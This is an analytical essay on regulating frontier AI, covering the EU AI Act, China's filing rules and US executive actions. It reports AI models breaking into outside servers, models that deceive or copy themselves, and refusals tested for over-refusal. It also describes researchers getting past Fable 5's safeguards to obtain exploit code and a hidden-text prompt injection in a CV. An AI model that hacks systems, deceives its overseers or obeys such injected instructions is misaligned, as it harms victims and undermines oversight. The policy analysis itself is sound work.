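No law clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case proves information-sharing rules need improvement. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), called for mandatory disclosure and mandatory independent tests. Anthropic's framework, written a month before the intrusion was disclosed, might not have required OpenAI to report it either. The framework defines a reportable incident as theft of a model's parameters, catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, or certain kinds of deception against the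 developer. A break-in at another company that injured nobody fits none of these well. The framework does require risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, but such a report can appear months after the event.

### Why drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly

Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Ezell objected in 2024 that frontier AI poorly meets the conditions that make drug approval work. With drugs, they argue, officials can tell what the product is, know roughly what can go wrong with it, and can see who is making and testing it.

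A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so the regulator can combine reports from thousands of patients. AI models, however, keep changing as developers and customers train them further on new data or connect them to software tools that give them new abilities. The regulator must decide which changes create a new product and whether evidence about one version applies to the next. A company that deploys a model built by another may also lack the expertise and access to test its own changes. Anthropic's framework partly addresses these problems by requiring a developer to publish a new system card when a release is materially more capable than earlier ones or less well protected. This requirement covers the developer's own updates reasonably well but hardly covers changes made by others.

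The second difficulty is uncertainty. Drug reviewers have decades of data on liver damage and can estimate how often a new drug will cause it. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two worse situations. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In the second, which Carpenter and Ezell call deep ambiguity, people cannot list all the possible events. Before the financial crisis of 2008, officials ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. People who test a model for dangers can make the same mistake, because they mostly look for dangers they have already imagined.

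Proponents can reply that they need not list every harm. Anthropic names four, and a regulator could refuse only models shown to be dangerous in one of those areas, without calculating the probability of disaster. This reply supports the power to refuse a model, but it gives less support to the claim that an approved model is safe, because passing tests for four dangers is little evidence about a fifth. Carpenter and Ezell also caution against the opposite error, in which officials conclude that they need the strictest possible rule because somebody has imagined the end of the world.

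Risks from AI can also cross borders. A bad drug mainly injures the patients who take it, while a model released in one country can enable an attack in another that refused to approve it. Approval in a single country would thus protect its people less than drug approval does, and developers might move to wherever the rules are weakest. In response, Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on compliance, at home and eventually abroad. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe long had looser drug rules than the United States but then tightened them, whereas a race to the bottom would have weakened the American rules. They also think regulators could detect large training runs by their cost and use of computing power, at least while only a few firms can afford them.

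Even established regulators struggle to enforce their demands for evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study the drugs further. An AI regulator would start with much less information about its industry than the FDA has.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of government approval for AI models. American drug regulators gained their veto late, and it grew stronger over decades as statistics, pharmacology and clinical trials improved. AI regulators could likewise learn what to measure through lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, before they receive the power to refuse approval. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if the first serious accident is catastrophic, society may get no second chance to learn. In his essay, Amodei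 also favors a gradual approach, but he allows that models may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need tougher rules than the ones he proposes.

### Whether leading firms are writing rules that suit them

When Amodei published the essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion about dominance is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a small one. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff documenting their assessments of catastrophic risk. They also suspected that approval regulation may work only in an industry with few firms.

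Anthropic's best answer is the scope of its proposal. The financial thresholds exempt start-ups and university laboratories, and the duties would fall on Anthropic itself. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Compliance would give no immunity from lawsuits, and states would keep their own powers unless Congress passed a law at least as strong. A firm looking only for protection would probably not ask for most of this. Amodei responds to the charge of marketing by saying that people fear AI because its risks are real. He rejects the view, common in the industry, that AI merely needs better publicity.

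The exemption protects a challenger only while it is small. A company whose research spending passed $1 billion would take on all the duties at once, while competing with firms that already had departments to handle them. The framework has no lighter tier in between, and adding one would weaken the accusation.

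## The European Union's product-safety approach

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), extends ordinary product-safety law to AI. Unlike Anthropic's framework, which puts every covered developer in a single tier, the Act has several tiers, and most of them depend on what a system is for, regardless of its maker's size. Once the Act's main rules apply, a company will have to check a program for ranking job applicants against a list of legal requirements before selling it, but not a spam filter built with the same techniques.

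The argument for regulating by use is that the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Face recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it is used to pick out a suspect in a crowd, but not when it is used to sort holiday photographs. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on this basis in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Parliament and the national governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

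The legislators based the checks on CE marking, the system that already covers toys, lifts and medical devices. The law states in general terms what a product must achieve, and European standards organisations, here CEN and CENELEC, write technical specifications for achieving it. A specification becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The maker signs a declaration and puts the letters CE on the product. The mark is the maker's own claim of conformity, although many shoppers probably take it for an official seal.

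The legislators reserved outside checks for a few kinds of AI system. They explained in the Act's recitals that professional certifiers knew product safety but had little experience with risks such as discrimination, so their role should stay small at first.

### The four tiers

The top tier consists of prohibited practices, which no assessment can make lawful. They include social scoring, AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to cause them serious harm, and, with narrow exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. Since 2 December 2026 the prohibitions have also covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban covers a general image generator, even if its maker never intended such images, when users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the maker has no reasonable safeguards.

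High-risk systems form the second tier, and their makers may sell them only after a conformity assessment. The third tier carries transparency duties, such as requiring chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine and deepfakes to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Everything else is minimal-risk and has no specific duties. The European Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU in this group, including spam filters and AI in video games. A product can belong to two tiers at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine.

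### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first applies to physical products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires an outside conformity assessment. In a lift, software that detects a trapped passenger would probably count as a safety component, but software that only saves electricity would not, unless its failure could endanger someone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this clarification in July 2026 as part of amending and simplifying the Act. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, alongside aircraft and cars. For products in that section, the AI requirements take effect mainly through each industry's own rules.

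The second way concerns uses, which Annex III groups into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The annex lists particular uses within each area. Under employment, for example, it lists recruitment but not planning business travel.

A system with one of these uses can still fall outside the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four grounds for this: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. None of these grounds applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically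 evaluates their personal characteristics.

The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market, decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must write down its reasons before sale, show them to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Under the original Act, the database entry would have included a short summary of those reasons. The Omnibus removed the summary, so outsiders will see which ground the provider relied on but not why the provider thinks it applies.

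### A CV-screening tool from classification to sale

Suppose a company in Ghent has built a tool that scores CVs against a job description and shows the recruiter the five highest-scoring candidates. The company plans to start selling it in January 2028, a month after the high-risk rules begin to apply to recruitment.

Under the draft guidelines on the European Commission's *Employment* page, this kind of tool is not exempt just because the recruiter is free to ignore its ranking, since the scores are a primary input to the decision. Scoring candidates' abilities also appears to be profiling, which would itself rule out the exemption. The guidelines do exempt a program that only extracts information from CVs into a searchable database, and one that schedules interviews. But adding just a button that sorts candidates by suitability would probably turn an exempt database into a high-risk system.

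Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the tool itself. Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. The company might find that the tool scores women lower because most past hires were men, or penalises a gap in employment after an illness. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone outside the top five without reading their applications. It then redesigns the tool or adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable, and tests the result against measures it chose beforehand.

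Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. CVs from Belgian bankers would be a poor basis for a hiring tool meant for Polish hospitals. The company must also look for bias and correct it, which is hard without knowing, for example, which candidates have a disability. Data protection law normally restricts the use of such information, but the Omnibus lets the company use it for this purpose if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. The company must delete the information afterwards.

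The company must also prepare technical documentation that lets an authority judge compliance (Article 11), build in automatic logs (Article 12) and give employers instructions that state the tool's accuracy and limits (Article 13). Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified documentation form. Article 14 requires a design that allows effective human oversight. The recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, avoid trusting it too much and override it. The company might show the reasons for each score, along with the candidates who narrowly missed the top five. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For example, a candidate could attack the tool by using white text to hide an instruction in a CV that tells it to award full marks.

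The company itself must have a quality management system under Article 17. The article lists thirteen elements, including procedures for design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping, as well as a scheme assigning responsibilities to managers and staff. This is the Act's main requirement for governance capability in the high-risk tier. Firms may scale the effort to their size as long as they provide the same level of protection.

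The company then carries out the conformity assessment. For a recruitment tool it does this alone, following the three steps in the European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024). It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the other requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, adds a digital CE mark, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. It can then start selling the tool without any official having examined it.

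After sale, the company monitors the tool's performance and corrects any faults. It must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the company would probably have to report systematic discrimination. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If the tool continues to learn after sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

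### When an outside body must check

Biometric systems are the only group in Annex III for which the Act can require assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the original rules, but the Omnibus has since revised the rules for products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose maker has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
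| Biometric system for which these do not exist, or whose maker has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Biometric system for police, migration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, where the notified-body procedure applies | A public market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| System in the other seven areas of Annex III, including recruitment | The maker alone |
| AI in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device or lift | Whoever the product's own law names. The maker may use a self-assessment option based on standards only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements |

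A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can demand further tests. A maker that needs the body's certificate cannot sell without it. The third row comes closest to approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, since a public authority must examine the evidence and agree before the police can use the system. Most high-risk AI outside physical products will not undergo such a check.

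### General-purpose models

General-purpose models have no single intended use, so the Act has a separate chapter for their providers. The Commission's AI Office enforces it. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models.

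The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, would cross that threshold after a thirtieth of its training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and carries no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

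The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the chapter writes a framework describing how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. For each model, it examines at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer decides by its own criteria whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if it is. It sends the AI Office a report with its evidence and reasoning, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

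The code also contains rules about the firm. Its eighth commitment requires developers to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At Heron's developer, a board committee might oversee cyber risk while the head of product owned it. A risk team would support and challenge the head of product, and auditors would give the board a separate opinion. The developer must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

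The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

These powers are strong, but they do not include prior approval. Heron's developer notifies the Commission and does not have to apply for approval. If the Commission does not reply, the developer may release the model, and the Commission has to find grounds to intervene. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that officials can evaluate a model before release. However, no rule makes the developer wait for the result. Anthropic's proposal is similar in this respect, but the EU arrangement differs in that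 the Commission can evaluate a model itself and act on what it finds.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act's prohibitions, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models are in force, but its high-risk tier is not. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they stand after the Omnibus.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
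| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions; duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Main transparency duties; enforcement of the general-purpose rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; duty to add machine-readable marks for generative systems already on sale before August |
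| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products, originally due in August 2027 |

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for recruitment tools and the other Annex III systems would have started. The legislators said they delayed those rules because standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements that companies would need. Developers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have a separate grace period until August 2027.

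High-risk systems already on sale when the new dates arrive will get a longer reprieve. If the company in Ghent starts selling its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption makes sense for a lift that will stay in a building for thirty years, but it gives a software maker a reason to rush to market before the deadline and then put off improvements. Competition will probably force most makers to update their products fairly soon, though.

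CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the standards. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286, which covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A company that follows it can expect authorities to presume that it meets Article 17. The standard does not specify how representative the company's CVs or how accurate its scores must be. This gap matters especially to biometric companies, which can assess their own systems only if standards or common specifications cover the technical requirements. Otherwise, every high-risk biometric system would need assessment by a notified body.

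Critics have also objected to how the standards are written, because committees outside the legislature will determine much of what the law means in practice. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to be more open about that work.

### Enforcement so far

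The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins at outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that officials could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was looking into both companies. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), says that the AI Office found the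 documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In late November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission as still questioning the two companies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI can say that the main intruder was a prototype it never meant to release. The Commission can answer that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already public, and that an attack on a real company's servers took place outside the laboratory. The Commission's case looks stronger for Sol than for the prototype. If the exclusion protects the prototype, the Act has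 the same gap as other rules that apply only from release.

### The objection to self-assessment

Many critics think it is a mistake to let makers assess most high-risk systems themselves. The company in Ghent profits if it concludes that its tool is fair. The law also leaves many decisions to the company, including how much remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike American car makers, it has no precise standard to certify against, because no harmonised standard yet defines a fair CV score. Candidates who are rejected unfairly are unlikely to complain, because they rarely know how the tool scored anyone else. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, find regulatory blind spots in how the Act assigns procedures to different systems.

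Defenders reply that self-assessment requires the company to document its tests, data choices and accountable managers. An authority can demand the file, examine the tool and impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. For a small or medium-sized company, the limit is the lower of the two. Sending every recruitment tool to a notified body would cost more and could create a long queue, and notified bodies have made serious mistakes with other products. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III without a new act of Parliament, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

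The reply is convincing only if authorities inspect. Discrimination will go undetected if nobody asks for the file, and national authorities were among the reasons for the delay. Recruitment would be a good candidate for random inspections, or for the Commission's power to extend outside checks, because regulators can't rely on a clear technical standard or on complaints from victims there.

Critics object even more to the exemption from the high-risk tier, which lets the maker judge whether its system needs a full self-assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on preventing circumvention, and an authority can reclassify a system and fine a maker that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But the authority has to notice the system first, and the Omnibus has made the public register less useful for finding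 such systems.

### The objection to intended use

A law organised by intended use fits general-purpose models badly. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page explains that, under the draft guidelines, classification begins with the purpose the provider specifies. A provider can truthfully describe its chatbot as a general assistant, while a personnel manager pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five. The manager is then using the chatbot much like the tool from Ghent, but without the bias tests, logs or instructions.

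In this case, the Act shifts the duties of a provider to whoever changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk. The personnel manager's employer could therefore have to set up a risk management process, prepare technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment for a chatbot it did not build. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A large AI company can put that prohibition in its terms of service, leaving the employer with duties it has little hope of fulfilling.

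This rule can be reasonably defended because the employer knows that it is ranking job applicants, while the AI company may not. An employer that wants to avoid the burden can also buy a tool from a provider that has done the compliance work. The chapter on general-purpose models also covers dangers that do not depend on a declared use, such as help with cyberattacks. It covers ordinary discrimination much less well, because its heavier duties concern large-scale harm, and a biased ranking may affect only the forty people whose CVs the manager pasted in.

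## Release decisions by the executive in China and the United States

By late November 2026 the European Commission had only questioned the companies behind the summer's break-ins. American officials had moved much faster in June, when a letter from the Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launching them. Since 2023, Chinese officials have required companies to get clearance before opening a chatbot to the public. Defenders of such arrangements see the release of a powerful model as a security matter, more like exporting arms than selling a lift, and would let the executive branch decide each case on its facts.

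The most obvious argument for letting the executive decide is speed. The EU's rules for recruitment tools will start to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed them. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the American letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. If a model really were helping people break into hospital computer systems, few would want to wait for a court hearing.

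The executive also has information that nobody else can use. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign counterpart is trying to obtain a particular model, or that the software running a power grid has a flaw the model could find. It can't publish either fact, so a private evaluator would have to judge the model without knowing them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration's reason for slowing one launch in June was to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

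Officials who decide case by case can also grant partial approval. They can let water system operators use a model to repair their own software before others get access, then widen access as the repairs spread. A statute could permit this too, but legislators would have to foresee which groups should come first. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and one of the sharpest critics of the Trump administration's conduct, concedes that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

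Outsiders find it hard to check decisions made this way. If officials use secret evidence to block one company's model but do not block a competitor's, the reason may be a real difference in danger, a mistake or a grudge. China has reduced this problem somewhat by publishing its test requirements.

### China's filing system

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a bank, for example, can process its internal documents with a model that the government has not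 cleared.

Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase comes from older internet rules, which Chinese regulators wrote with blogs, forums and chat groups in mind. Officials read it broadly, so a company will probably need clearance before offering a general chatbot to the public.

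The provider tests its own service, or hires a laboratory to do it, and writes a security assessment. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration with a description of the model and its training data, the rules its staff used to label that data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials try out the service and can ask for changes. The national administration makes the final decision and adds the service to a public list. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing how models answered large numbers of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

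Chinese officials call the procedure a filing, which suggests mere notification, but in practice a provider that needs a filing number waits for it before launching. The first companies received clearance at the end of August 2023, and Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August. Calling the procedure a filing has a legal advantage, because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let a central government department create a new licence through its own rules, and the Interim Measures are departmental rules.

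A company that builds a product on another developer's filed model follows a lighter procedure. For example, a travel firm that connects its booking app to a filed chatbot doesn't have to repeat the full assessment. It registers the feature with its provincial office and displays the model's name and filing number. This saves work for small firms, but it assumes that the model will still behave well with the travel firm's own instructions and data.

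At the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services and 105 registered ones. A year later the number of filed services had passed 700. The system can therefore handle many applications, but its strictness is hard to judge from these figures because the administration does not publish how many services it rejected or sent back for changes.

### The tests in the Chinese standard

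A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the security assessment should contain. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and largely follows a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in early 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers use it because officials judge filings by it.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
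|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords or a classifier | 10 per cent of the data | 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to a bank of at least 2,000 test questions | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
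| Questions the model should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | No more than 5 per cent refused |

The provider must also examine each source of training data before using it, and reject a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or harmful.

The tests in the last two rows of the table check for opposite faults. A nervous company could pass the refusal test by making its chatbot decline every question about Chinese politics, history or religion. But that chatbot would fail the other test, because the bank of questions it should answer covers the same subjects, along with topics such as gender, age and health. Few Western proposals for testing models penalize refusing too much.

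The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system, harm to the national image, terrorism, violence and pornography. The second covers discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health. The third covers commercial wrongs such as theft of trade secrets, and the fourth covers violations of individuals' rights, including privacy and reputation. The fifth covers inaccuracy and unreliability in services where mistakes are especially serious, such as medical advice.

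Most of the assessment therefore measures what a model writes. The pass marks are reasonable for that purpose, since one offensive answer in twenty is embarrassing but rarely disastrous. They would be much too low for testing whether a model refuses to give dangerous technical help. If a model refuses a forbidden request 95 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses 14 times in a row is 0.95^14, or about 49 per cent, so a patient attacker would probably succeed.

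The sample is also small. A provider may pass the refusal test with 15 failures in 300 questions. A model that refuses only 93 per cent of such questions would fail 21 times on average, but it would still pass about one test in ten by chance. The provider also writes the question bank and runs the first tests, so the officials' own trials matter a good deal.

The 2024 document mentioned models that deceive people, copy themselves or help with malware and biological or chemical weapons. It advised providers to pay attention to these long-term risks but set no test or pass mark for them. So a model could pass every numerical test in the table and still be able to find and exploit flaws in banking software.

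Chinese policy has since begun to cover more of these dangers. In September 2025 a standards body under the Cyberspace Administration published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses risks from development to use, including loss of control. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These are mostly statements of direction and do not yet add a cyber or weapons test with a pass mark to the filing procedure.

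In August 2026, Compliance Week, a trade publication for corporate lawyers and auditors, published *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. The title suggests that China would be ready for a model like Anthropic's Mythos. The procedure is ready, since officials already see public services before launch and could add new tests without creating a new agency. But the existing tests would not identify such a model.

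### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had promised to keep the government out of the AI industry's way, and on his first day back in office he cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the discussion. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, and some officials wanted the government to get early access to models without the power to block their release.

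Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute threshold, so a model trained with little compute could qualify if it has strong hacking skills.

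The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was still building was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model early. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the 30 days come before release to these partners, not public release. If the government uses all 30 days and the partners then use the model for three weeks, the public could get it more than seven weeks after the government does.

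Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, an account of the reaction on the conservative site NewsBusters, quotes the investor and Trump adviser David Sacks as saying that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime. This overstates the clause, which prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for a licence but not from using other laws. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have.

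Classifying the benchmark makes sense because publishing the hacking tests would help developers train models to do badly on them and show attackers what officials fear. But the threshold is also secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know beforehand whether their models were covered, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria. It added that foreign developers might hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

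The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies further gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. The government would also collect sensitive details about the most capable models, which would make its systems a target. The order provides no new money for this work. It is also narrower than the earlier Biden order because it concentrates on cyberattacks and has no comparable test for biological weapons or loss of control.

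### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

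Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

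Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details and that officials had described the evidence to the company only verbally.

Anthropic later gave a technical response in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The weaker models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but according to Spencer Fane's account, more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. On the public evidence, the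 order removed little danger and deprived many defenders of a useful tool. The government may have had other evidence. That possibility is the best argument for classified decisions, but it also means that nobody outside the government can settle the question.

The legal basis was new because no earlier "is informed" letter had covered every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department has long sent these private notices to tell an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

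Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority.

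On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria Anthropic had to meet, and who would decide when access could resume. A company seeking a drug approval or an aircraft certificate would know most of these answers before applying.

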